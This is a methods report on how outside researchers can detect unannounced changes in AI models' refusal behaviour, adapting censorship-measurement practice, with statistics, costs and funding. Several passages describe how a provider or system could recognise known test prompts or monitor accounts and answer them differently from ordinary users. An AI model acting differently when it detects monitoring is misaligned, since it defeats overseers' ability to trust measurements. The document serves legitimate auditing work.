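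## Which censorship-measurement practices carry over to AI models

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires companies to announce most changes in what their models refuse, so outsiders have to find those changes by measurement. Censorship researchers have learned how to detect changes in website blocking, often from their own mistakes. The table compares their main practices with the nearest equivalents for AI models.

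| Practice | Nearest equivalent for AI models | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Vantage points | Accounts, countries, languages, apps and APIs | With changes |
| Fixed test lists | Prompts with frozen wording | With changes |
| Stable target names | One name per product, with the model's identifier saved separately | With changes |
| Repetition before confirming | Many answers to each prompt, before and after a suspected change | With changes |
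| Fingerprints of known blocks | Error codes and canned messages | Whole for filters, not at all for refusals the model writes itself |
| Automatic event detection | Change detectors and tests on refusal rates | With changes |
| Corroboration | Other access routes, other methods and company changelogs | With changes |
| Open raw data | Every answer, error code and model identifier | Whole, except that some prompts should stay private |
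| Control measurements | Published weights, or a closed model's recorded past | Whole for open weights, only in part for closed models |

### Vantage points

Measurement results can depend on where the test is run. Razaghpanah and colleagues mention that Britain's academic network is not covered by the web filters introduced under David Cameron's government, so a researcher testing from a university would have missed them. A monitor that tests a model only through an API could make the same mistake. The Grok incidents on X, GPT-4o's flattery in ChatGPT and the Claude Code bug all affected products that an API test could not cover.

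Language also works as a vantage point. DeepSeek refused almost the same share of entries on sensitive Chinese topics in English and in Chinese, but Dai and colleagues found that the topics differed. In English it most often refused pages on freedom of speech and liberalism in China, while in Chinese it most often refused pages on the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. Tracking only the total share of refusals would have missed this difference.

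Country and account are harder to vary. A VPN changes the network address, but a provider may instead use the country where someone registered the account. Volunteers' own accounts would give the most realistic answers, but they contain private histories that nobody else can reproduce. A practical compromise is to keep a few accounts solely for measurement, with memory turned off, and accept that they represent new users better than regular ones.

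The monitor should record the details of its vantage point with every answer. On 16 June 2022, Censored Planet's tests of a VPN company's website from one Egyptian network gave contradictory results, with some connections reset and others timing out. Sundara Raman and colleagues resolved the contradiction by adding the name of the organisation behind each server, which showed that a single organisation was sending the resets. For AI models, the equivalent details are the subscription, app version, language, country and account settings.

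### Test lists, names and repetition

Frozen prompts avoid the dead links that spoil lists of websites, but responses to them can change as models are trained on more recent data. AI Watchman uses Wikipedia pages saved in June 2025. GPT-4.1 refused some of them on the grounds that they described events after its training data ended, and GPT-5 refused the page "Tech bro" because it could not verify recent claims about real people. A newer model may have those events in its training data and accept the same pages, which would lower the refusal rate even if the provider had not relaxed any rule. A monitor should therefore regularly add recent pages and run them alongside the old ones, to tell whether refusals fell because the list aged or because the model became more permissive.

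Censors can read the Citizen Lab's public test lists, but they cannot easily distinguish a volunteer's test from ordinary browsing. An AI provider receives the exact text of each prompt, so it could search for any test prompts that had been published. The monitor should keep some prompts private, at least for a year or two, and publish the rest with all the answers. If answers to the private prompts changed while answers to similar public ones did not, that would be suspicious.

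OONI's rule that a target needs a stable name is harder to apply to AI models, because the provider controls the names. Monitors can solve this by keeping two series of measurements, one that follows a product, such as the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, through every replacement, and one that follows a dated snapshot until the provider retires it. If only the product's answers change, the provider has probably replaced the model or changed something around it.

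OONI repeats tests to rule out faulty connections, whereas AI monitors need repeats to measure how often a model refuses, because a model may refuse the same prompt three times out of four without any fault. To detect a change in that rate, they also need repeats from before the change. AI Watchman ran its hundred repeats on abortion only after the apparent rise, so it had no earlier set to compare them with. It is better to spend part of the budget on repeats in every round than to save them for suspicious results.

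### Fingerprints, detectors and corroboration

DeepSeek's "Content Exists Risk" error and Anthropic's "frontier_llm" refusal category are close equivalents of a block page, since each appears only when the system refuses. As with block pages, counting them gives a minimum. The count misses refusals that the model writes itself, which have no fixed text to match.

Censored Planet also keeps fingerprints of harmless failures, and AI monitors should do the same. In its web data for January to September 2022, about 16.6 million responses matched pages known not to be censorship, such as a website's own refusal to serve certain countries. Only about 743,000 matched known block pages. For an AI monitor, harmless failures include outages, answers cut off at a length limit and the rate-limit errors that Chauvin and colleagues encountered in their border-input study. If the monitor recorded these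 as refusals, heavy traffic at the provider could be mistaken for a new policy.

Automatic detection is easier to test on AI models than on censored networks. Sundara Raman and colleagues point out that censorship researchers cannot reliably observe what traffic would have looked like without interference, which makes their methods hard to calibrate. An AI researcher can train an open-weight model to refuse questions about abortion and count how often a detector flags the change. The TinyChange benchmark already runs this kind of test for general changes to a model, and a version built around refusals would show much more directly what a monitor like AI Watchman misses.

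CenDTect groups websites that a censor blocks together, and this practice should also carry over. When a provider tightens a rule, this will probably affect several related prompts at once, so a detector could look for groups of prompts whose refusal rates change on the same date. Looking for such groups might have shown whether GPT-5's two abortion refusals were part of a wider change.

Agreement between two monitors is weaker evidence for AI models than for censorship. OONI and Censored Planet reach a country over different connections, whereas two monitors of GPT-4.1 both depend on OpenAI's servers. If they agree, an error in either monitor's code is unlikely, but a temporary fault at OpenAI could give both a wrong result. Open-weight models allow a better check because several companies host them. Chauvin and colleagues found that the odds of a prompt being a border input on one host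 were 2.4 times as high if it was a border input on another host of the same model than if it was not. If a shared border input stops working on only one host, the change probably occurred on that host.

### What can serve as a control for a closed model

For open-weight models, the published weights are the control. Chauvin and colleagues cite a particularly strict version of this comparison, Token-DiFR, which runs a trusted copy of the model using the host's random seed, the starting number for its random draws. Both copies should then choose the same tokens, which removes most of the randomness from the comparison.

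Nobody outside the company can run a closed model, so monitors have to use imperfect controls. Censorship researchers do this too, as OONI did when it relied on Tor. The more important difference is that the company being monitored also supplies the control. Russia can block the BBC's website at home but cannot alter the page that the BBC sends to a reader in Canada. OpenAI supplies both the answer that a monitor suspects and every other current answer from the same model, so a single change at the company can affect the test and the control together.

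Answers that outsiders have already saved do not have this problem, because the company cannot alter them. Dai and colleagues used saved results to date an old moderation model that OpenAI still offered under the name "text-moderation-latest". They sent it texts whose results earlier research had saved, received matching results, and concluded that it was the July 2024 version. A moderation model suits this method because it nearly always returns the same result for the same text. For a chatbot, the monitor would need many saved answers to each prompt.

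The past is still an incomplete control. It starts only when somebody begins to save answers, so it could not have revealed Claude Fable 5's hidden limit, which was there from the first day. Other things also change between two measurements, including the news and the monitor's own code. A monitor can rule out many of these explanations with additional controls:

- Harmless prompts sent in the same hour would expose an outage or a general change in the model.
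- An open-weight model on the monitor's own computer, queried with the same code, would expose a mistake in that code.
- A rival company's model would help to expose effects of the news, and of errors in the way the monitor processes answers.

If the answers on one sensitive subject change while all of these stay steady, the best remaining explanation is a change at the provider that affects that subject. This comparison is about as close to a true control as an outsider can get, but it would not establish whether anyone at the company intended the change.

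The provider could supply a better control by proving that an answer came from an agreed set of weights. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues describe two methods, zkLLM and TOPLOC. zkLLM uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm a calculation without revealing the weights, but each proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. TOPLOC requires far less computing. Both need the provider's cooperation. A proof about the weights would also not cover the filters, routers and system prompts, where many of the changes of 2025 and 2026 took place.

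Even good controls work only if the provider treats the monitor like other customers. The provider knows the monitor's account, payment details and every earlier prompt, so it could keep its answers to known test prompts unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk creating inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Their argument is persuasive for large companies but less so for a small reseller with little reputation to lose.

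Accidental special treatment is probably more common. A server at the hosting company GoDaddy once flagged Censored Planet's measurements as an attempted attack and returned an "Access Denied" page. An account that sends hundreds of sensitive prompts a day may also look like misuse, and OpenAI has already diverted some Codex users to a weaker model on suspicion of misuse. If that happened to a monitor's account, the monitor would be measuring the effect of its own prompts. Sending a sample of the same prompts from an account without that history would help detect this.

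### Did GPT-4.1 change in August 2025?

Two of the monitors seem to have produced conflicting results for GPT-4.1. AI Watchman recorded a rise in refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image" from 20% on 18 August 2025 to 60% on 1 September. Chauvin and colleagues found no change on any of the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked, each for an average of just over four months.

The two records very probably overlap. The log-probability study charts GPT-4.1's values over two weeks in August. It also reports, to within an hour, when OpenRouter began rejecting one-token requests for GPT-4.1 on 24 September, which suggests the study's hourly requests were still running then. AI Watchman dates each answer by the day its batch finished, and a round takes about ten days, so the change it may have detected could have happened any time from about 8 August to 1 September.

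The steady log probabilities are good evidence that OpenAI did not replace GPT-4.1 with a substantially different version or put new instructions before every prompt, since either would probably have changed the response to "x". They do not exclude a little further training, which could change the answer to a borderline page without triggering the study's strict alarm rule.

A separate filter could fully reconcile the two results, because it could react to a page about Israel and ignore the letter "x". This is less likely because GPT-4.1 refused in ordinary sentences and mostly cited length, an odd reason for a political filter to produce, and OpenAI's public filter had not become stricter about Israel. A hidden filter could still have added an instruction or sent the page to another model, but there is no direct evidence that one did.

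The two studies also used different access routes. AI Watchman used OpenAI's Batch API, which accepts requests in bulk and returns the answers later at a lower price. The log-probability study sent single requests, apparently through OpenRouter. A model can change on one route but not another. The log-probability study detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service between June and December 2025, but none in a dated GPT-4o snapshot at OpenAI. However, nothing indicates that OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-4.1 for batches that August.

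Chance could easily explain the figures for Israel. If GPT-4.1 had a constant 40% chance of refusing each of ten pages, it would refuse two or fewer in one round and six or more in a later one in about 3% of pairs of rounds. If its 173 inconsistent pages made up 15 such topics, at least one topic would show a jump like this in about a third of all pairs. The round of 18 August was also incomplete, which adds to the doubt.

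Chance explains the overall figures less well. GPT-4.1 refused 95 of 2,650 entries on 18 August and 183 of 3,774 on 26 August. At the earlier rate, the 1,124 additional entries would have added about 40 refusals, but the total rose by 88. The entries missing from the earlier round may have covered more sensitive subjects, or the second attempt with a shortened page may have worked less well in the later round. GPT-4.1 may also have become slightly stricter about many subjects, which would be a real change but would not suggest a policy on Israel. The total then rose only slightly, to 194 on 1 September.

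The two monitors therefore do not contradict each other. The most likely explanation for the jump on Israel is a mixture of borderline pages and an incomplete round, with a small unannounced update as the main alternative. Anyone can check which pages the incomplete round covered, because AI Watchman publishes its responses page by page. Researchers could also send the ten pages to GPT-4.1 a hundred times each, through both the Batch API and the ordinary one, before OpenAI shuts the model down in January 2027. Chance would become a more plausible explanation if GPT-4.1 now refuses several of them about half the time, and a less plausible one if it always or never refuses them, although the model may have changed since 2025.

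### Risks to the people who measure

People who test forbidden websites may get into trouble with the police. Razaghpanah and colleagues wrote in 2016 that researchers had judged the risk in some places, such as Syria, too high for volunteers. OONI protects its volunteers by identifying the network rather than the person in its results, while Censored Planet needs no volunteers.

Researchers who audit AI models usually risk much less than people who measure Internet censorship. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. A ban is minor compared with arrest, but it can end a series of measurements that took years to build. Some people could face both risks. Someone in China who asks DeepSeek's app about banned subjects uses an account that may identify them,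 so a volunteer programme there would need protections at least as strong as OONI's.

The risk of a ban depends on the method. Dai and colleagues paid for ordinary API access, kept within OpenAI's rate limits and asked the models to copy encyclopedia pages, which gives a company little reason to object. A monitor is more likely to break a company's terms if it automates a chat app, opens many accounts or asks about weapons to see whether the model still refuses. But a monitor would have to do these things to detect some of the most important changes.

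### Safe harbour for auditors

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that follows certain rules. Security researchers in the United States have had some protection since 2022, when, according to CyberScoop, the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy concerns criminal charges, so it does not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

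In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, announced a safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as conventional security. It applies only to systems the adopting organisation owns or controls. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that does not commit it to the safe harbour. The announcement contains no explicit promise to keep researchers' accounts open.

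*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes protecting researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions if they meet stated conditions. Developers could offer this protection without waiting for a law by publishing permission to test their systems and promising not to retaliate.

These proposals grew out of the practice of finding a flaw and reporting it to the company, which is only partly what a long-running monitor does. OpenAI, for example, invites good-faith researchers to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". But a model that has started to refuse questions about abortion may be working as the company intends, and the monitor's purpose is to tell the public about the change. A safe harbour for monitors would have to cover repeated measurement and publication explicitly.

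Company-approved testing is growing, but it cannot reliably show how a model behaves for ordinary customers. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators and that people questioned the field's independence. A company can also easily recognise an evaluator it has invited, so the evaluator may receive different answers from those customers get.

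A safe harbour could create the same difficulty if researchers had to register their accounts before testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* would allow whether a researcher had met the conditions to be decided afterwards. A monitor could then test the model through ordinary accounts and, if the company objected, use its saved prompts and logs to show that it had followed the rules.

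## A monitor worked through with error rates and costs

Researchers who are free to test a company's models still have to decide how often to query them, how many refusals count as a change, and how much they can afford to spend. In the example below, an invented research group sets up a monitor for one model at GPT-4.1's prices. Most of the other figures come from published studies and price lists.

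The monitor has two tiers. Tier one checks every hour whether the model has changed in any way. Tier two measures refusals by asking the model once a week to repeat 520 Wikipedia pages, ten from each of AI Watchman's 52 categories. If either tier raises an alarm, the monitor sends all 520 pages another six times. Chauvin and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for their log-probability test, which could run often and "route alerts to more comprehensive investigations".

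### False alarms from the hourly detector

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities, so tier one uses border inputs, the prompts whose most likely first tokens are almost tied. Chauvin and colleagues proved a limit on false alarms for a simple version of this test, which reports a change whenever a token appears in only one of the two sets of answers. If $k$ tokens are equally likely and the monitor collects $n$ new answers to compare with a large baseline, the chance of a false alarm is at most about

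$$k\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^n$$

With two tied tokens and 15 answers, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 16,384 per test, or about one false alarm in two years of hourly tests. With three tied tokens, it is 0.7%, or about 60 false alarms a year. The group therefore has to find out how many tokens are tied before it chooses $n$.

Using all 15 requests on one prompt is also risky, because an update may leave that prompt's tie intact. In tests on altered models, five prompts with ten answers each worked better than one prompt with fifty. The group uses five prompts with three answers each and looks for an average distance of at least 0.5 from the baseline. When the ties are even, chance alone produces that distance in 1 of 1,024 tests, or nearly nine times a year. To filter out these chance results without a four-day rule, the group repeats a suspicious test an hour later and raises an alarm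 only if the second test also reaches 0.5. If the tests are independent, chance would produce two such results in a row less than once a century.

The real rate will be higher, since server load could push several ties the same way for hours. The group should run the detector for a few weeks and count its alarms before relying on it.

### Fifty-two chances of a false alarm each week

In AI Watchman's data, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of pages on average. Suppose every page has that chance of refusal, and the monitor raises an alarm when the model refuses two or more of the ten pages in a category. The chance of a false alarm in one category is

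$$1-0.988^{10}-10\times0.012\times0.988^{9}\approx0.6\%$$

That seems safe, but the monitor checks 52 categories. It can expect 0.3 false alarms per run, or about 16 a year.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a run below 5%, each category's chance of a false alarm must be below 0.05/52, or about 0.1%. A threshold of three refusals meets this standard, with about one false alarm in a hundred runs, but it misses more real changes. If the model started refusing 20% of prompts in a category, a threshold of two would detect the change in a single run 62% of the time, and a threshold of three only 32% of the time.

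A group that wants leads to investigate can use a less strict correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It ranks the 52 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank $i$ at which the p-value is no larger than $i\times q/52$. It then reports every category up to that rank. If $q$ is 10%, at most about a tenth of the reported changes will be false on average.

Both corrections need accurate p-values, but the calculation above assumes that the model is equally likely to refuse every page, which is not true of real models. DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of the English pages. If every page had a 2.5% chance of refusal in each round, about 370 pages would have had inconsistent results over five rounds. Dai and colleagues found only seven, so DeepSeek refused almost every page either in all five rounds or in none.

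A few borderline pages can therefore cause most of the false alarms. Suppose the model refuses 12 of the 520 pages half of the time and never refuses the rest. Its average refusal rate is still about 1.2%. If six categories contain two of these pages each, each category has a 25% chance of two refusals, and the monitor raises an average of 1.5 false alarms per run instead of 0.3. If four categories contain three each, even the threshold of three produces a false alarm every second run on average. Borderline pages probably cluster like this because the pages in a category share a subject.

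The group can avoid this problem by comparing each category with its own past instead of the model's average. Unequal rates within a category do not cause extra false alarms, as long as the pages stay the same. If the model always refuses four of ten pages and never refuses the others, the count is four every week. If it refuses each of the ten pages 40% of the time, the count can easily be two one week and six the next. A test that assumes equal rates therefore overestimates the noise in a fixed set of pages with unequal rates, so it raises fewer false alarms.

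### How many answers a follow-up needs

Suppose the refusal rate in one category rises from 20% to 60%, as GPT-4.1's seemed to do for Israel's global image. To compare an old rate $p_1$ with a new rate $p_2$, the monitor needs this many answers from each period:

$$n=\frac{\left[z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates, $z_\alpha$ depends on the false-alarm rate and $z_\beta$ on the power. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives $z_\alpha=3.29$, and a power of 90% gives $z_\beta=1.28$:

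$$n=\frac{(3.29\times0.693+1.28\times0.632)^2}{0.4^2}\approx60$$

The example monitor has enough answers for each category, with 60 old ones from its last six weekly runs and 60 new ones from the follow-up. Across 52 categories, a follow-up has about a 5% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Smaller changes need far more answers.

| Change in refusal rate | Answers needed in each period |
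|---|---|
| 20% to 60% | 60 |
| 20% to 40% | 217 |
| 20% to 30% | 781 |
| 1.2% to 5% | 867 |

With only 60 answers from each period, the monitor would detect a rise from 20% to 40% less than one time in five.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but answers that arrive together may come from the same overloaded server. If the correlation between any two answers is $\rho$, then $n$ answers are equivalent to only $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.05 would make 60 answers equivalent to about 15. The group should therefore spread the six repeats over two or three days.

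### Adding up weak evidence

Collecting 217 answers would take 22 weekly runs. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect the same rise sooner because it keeps a running total of the evidence. E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954, and Chauvin and colleagues mention it as a possible improvement to their log-probability test.

To look for a rise from 20% to 40%, the monitor gives each response a score. A refusal is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds $\ln 2$, or 0.693. An answer is only three quarters as likely, so it subtracts 0.288. If the model refuses $r_t$ of the ten pages in week $t$, the total becomes

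$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+0.693\,r_t-0.288\,(10-r_t)\right)$$

The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay the detection of a later change. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold $h$. If the scores are right, false alarms in one category are on average at least $e^h$ weeks apart. To allow at most about one false alarm a year across 52 categories, the group needs $e^h=52\times52=2{,}704$, so $h$ is about 7.9.

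In this made-up series, the true refusal rate is 20% for four weeks and 40% from week 5.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals out of ten | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 8.3 |

The alarm comes in week 11. Testing each week separately at the 0.1% level would not have raised it, because that test requires seven refusals in a single week and no week had that many. The total was last at zero in week 4, which suggests the change began around then.

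Categories that the model seldom refuses need different scores. When the monitor is set to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 1.2% to 20%, each refusal adds 2.81 to the total and each answer subtracts 0.21. In September 2025, GPT-5 refused two of ten abortion pages, which would have brought the total to 3.9, about half of what an alarm requires. If the model had kept refusing two pages a week, the alarm would have come in the third week. The CUSUM therefore ignores brief coincidences, but it can also miss a policy that lasts only a week or two.

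The CUSUM also depends heavily on the baseline. If the true rate in the example had been 30% from the start, the total would have tended to rise slowly and eventually trigger an alarm without any change in the model's behaviour. An estimate of 20% based on 60 answers has a standard error of about five points, so among dozens of categories, one estimate could easily be ten points off. The group should keep updating its baselines during quiet periods and check every CUSUM alarm with a follow-up.

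### Why the refusal test can't wait for an alarm

Tier two runs every week because tier one can't detect a filter that reacts only to certain subjects. The weekly test has some chance of finding such a filter if its list includes pages on those subjects. This costs more than running tier two only when tier one raises an alarm.

Collecting answers on a schedule also provides the earlier answers needed for every comparison. A monitor that began collecting only after an alarm would have 60 answers from after the change and none from before it.

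A third reason is that refusal rates sometimes change when the model hasn't. If the group measured them only after alarms, it might find a shift after three of ten alarms and blame the updates. Weekly measurements might show that refusal rates shift just as often when tier one raises no alarm.

Comparing the two tiers also gives a hint about the cause of a change. If tier one raises an alarm while refusals stay steady, that suggests an update or a new server. If refusals rise in one category without an alarm from tier one, that suggests a filter or a router, although a small amount of further training is also possible.

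### What the monitor costs

Dai and colleagues paid about $55 for each run of GPT-4.1, $150 to $210 for GPT-5, and $10 for DeepSeek in both languages. They estimate that running all three models weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300, and that repeating the queries to measure random variation could raise the total a hundredfold, to more than a million dollars.

The hourly tests are much cheaper. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, tracking log probabilities costs $0.14 a year and tracking border inputs about $2.20. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the same prices for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1. At the ordinary model's prices of $2 and $8, the tests would cost about $0.09 and $1.50 a year. Across the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, most of them cheap, hourly border-input tests would average $0.52 a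 year, and finding the prompts cost less than a cent per endpoint.

AI Watchman spent $55 on answers to 3,121 pages, or about 1.8 cents each. The illustrative monitor's follow-up needs 3,120 answers, so at that rate it also costs about $55. The budget allows for six follow-ups a year because the two studies by Chauvin and colleagues found between 0.9 and 2.4 suspected changes per endpoint per year, and the weekly test will raise some additional alarms.

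| Part of the monitor | Requests a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly detector | 131,400 | $1.50 |
| Weekly refusal test | 27,040 | $480 |
| Six follow-ups | 18,720 | $330 |

The total of about $810 covers one model in one language through one API, and it gives results only for categories of pages. To detect the same change on a single page, the group would need 60 answers for that page from each period. Sixty repeats of 50 pages would cost $53, about as much as a full AI Watchman run, and 60 repeats of all 3,121 pages would cost $3,300.

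GPT-4.1 is useful here only for its prices, because OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027. A group that began weekly tests in early December 2026 would complete its six-week baseline only days before losing the model. The next table estimates the cost of a full AI Watchman run at OpenAI's September 2026 batch prices. At those prices, GPT-4.1's $55 bill covers a run's 18.8 million input tokens and about 9 million output tokens. GPT-5's higher bill implies 28 to 40 million output tokens, probably because it reasons before it answers and OpenAI charges for the reasoning.

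| Model | Batch price per million tokens (input / output) | If it writes as much as GPT-4.1 | If it writes as much as GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.60 | $7 | $18–26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5 / $25 | $320 | $790–1,090 |

The whole illustrative monitor would therefore cost between about $110 and $380 a year on Luna, and between $4,700 and $16,000 on Astra.

Tier one may not work on Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists "low" as the least reasoning a developer can request, and the border-input test fails where the provider hides the reasoning. A possible replacement is the random-choice test that Miao and colleagues designed for relays. A daily test would cost between $1 and $18 a year at the prices of their audits.

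The group can also save money on tier two by limiting output to 100 tokens, which would cut the cost of a GPT-4.1 run to about $20. Output accounts for about two thirds of the cost of a full run, and most of it only repeats a Wikipedia page. With the limit, the monitor would still record most open refusals, but it would miss answers that stop halfway or leave passages out. Repeats can also be cheaper, because on its newer models OpenAI bills input it has recently processed at a tenth of the normal rate. The moderation endpoint is free, so the monitor can test that filter as often as the rate limits allow.

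### What to store

| Record | What it helps to detect or rule out |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt, page revision and settings | A change in the monitor's own requests |
| Time of each request and answer | Daily cycles and short outages |
| Model name requested, model name returned and system fingerprint | A redirect, or a new mix of configurations |
| Stop reason, error code and token counts | A filter, or text added to the prompt |
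| Complete answer | New wording in refusals |
| Account, country, language and type of API | A difference between vantage points |
| Versions of the monitor's code and refusal classifier | A change in the measuring system |

Exact times let the group match changes in refusals to alarms from the hourly detector. A year of the illustrative monitor's answers would take up roughly half a gigabyte, which is easy to store. The group could also publish a hash of each week's file, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone alters it. Outsiders could then check that nobody had rewritten the record after a dispute began.

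The refusal classifier needs version numbers of its own. A list of phrases built from a model's first run, like AI Watchman's, can miss refusals that the model words differently later. Suppose the true refusal rate is $r$, the classifier recognises a share $s$ of refusals, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the other responses. The measured rate is

$$m=s\,r+f\,(1-r)$$

If $r$ is 4%, $s$ is 95% and $f$ is 0.2%, the monitor reports a refusal rate of 4.0%. If the model rewords its refusals and $s$ drops to 60%, the monitor reports 2.6%, although the model refuses as often as before.

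To catch this, someone should regularly read a random sample of the responses the classifier did not flag. In the example, a sample of 200 would have a 96% chance of containing at least one missed refusal. The group would then write a new version of the classifier, run it on every response saved since the start, and publish the old and new series side by side. It should never overwrite the old labels, because earlier reports relied on them.

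### Who pays for years of measurement

These budgets cover only API fees. Dai and colleagues also needed time to check responses by hand, and a co-author who was a native Chinese speaker. They expect that full-scale monitoring may require new funding, institutional support or cooperation between research groups. Even small bills can end a project, as when DailyBench stopped after spending about $200.

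OONI has operated since 2012 with support from many funders, but a significant part of its budget came from US government grants and contracts. In 2025, the government cut much of its funding for Internet freedom. In its donation appeal, *Protect Our Internet. Document Censorship* (2025), OONI pointed to more than 80 research reports based on its data and warned that its work was at risk. OONI says the appeal raised €45,108.

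Crowdfunding has brought in even less. In 2026, the organisation behind the anonymity network Tor ran a campaign for ten projects, in which matching funds depended mainly on how many people donated to each. The Tor Project's *Funding internet freedom together* reports that the ten shared $201,481, of which $111,119 went to a web browser for iPhones. OONI received $986 in direct donations, evidently because people give more readily to a tool they use than to a database. The matching formula would have added about $1,400, but the organisers guaranteed every project a total of $5,000.

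The Tor Project warns against depending on any single funder, because one decision can then stop the work. For an AI monitor, the obvious large funder would be an AI company. If the company gave the monitor free API credits, it would know which account belonged to the monitor, and its funding would give readers reason to doubt a favourable result.

OONI's priorities for 2026 are to keep its data available and its app working, while new projects depend on funding. The operators of an AI monitor could also decide in advance what to cut first. Halving the number of pages in the weekly test would save $240 a year and make the results less precise. Stopping the test for three months would save only $120, and nobody could collect the missing answers later.
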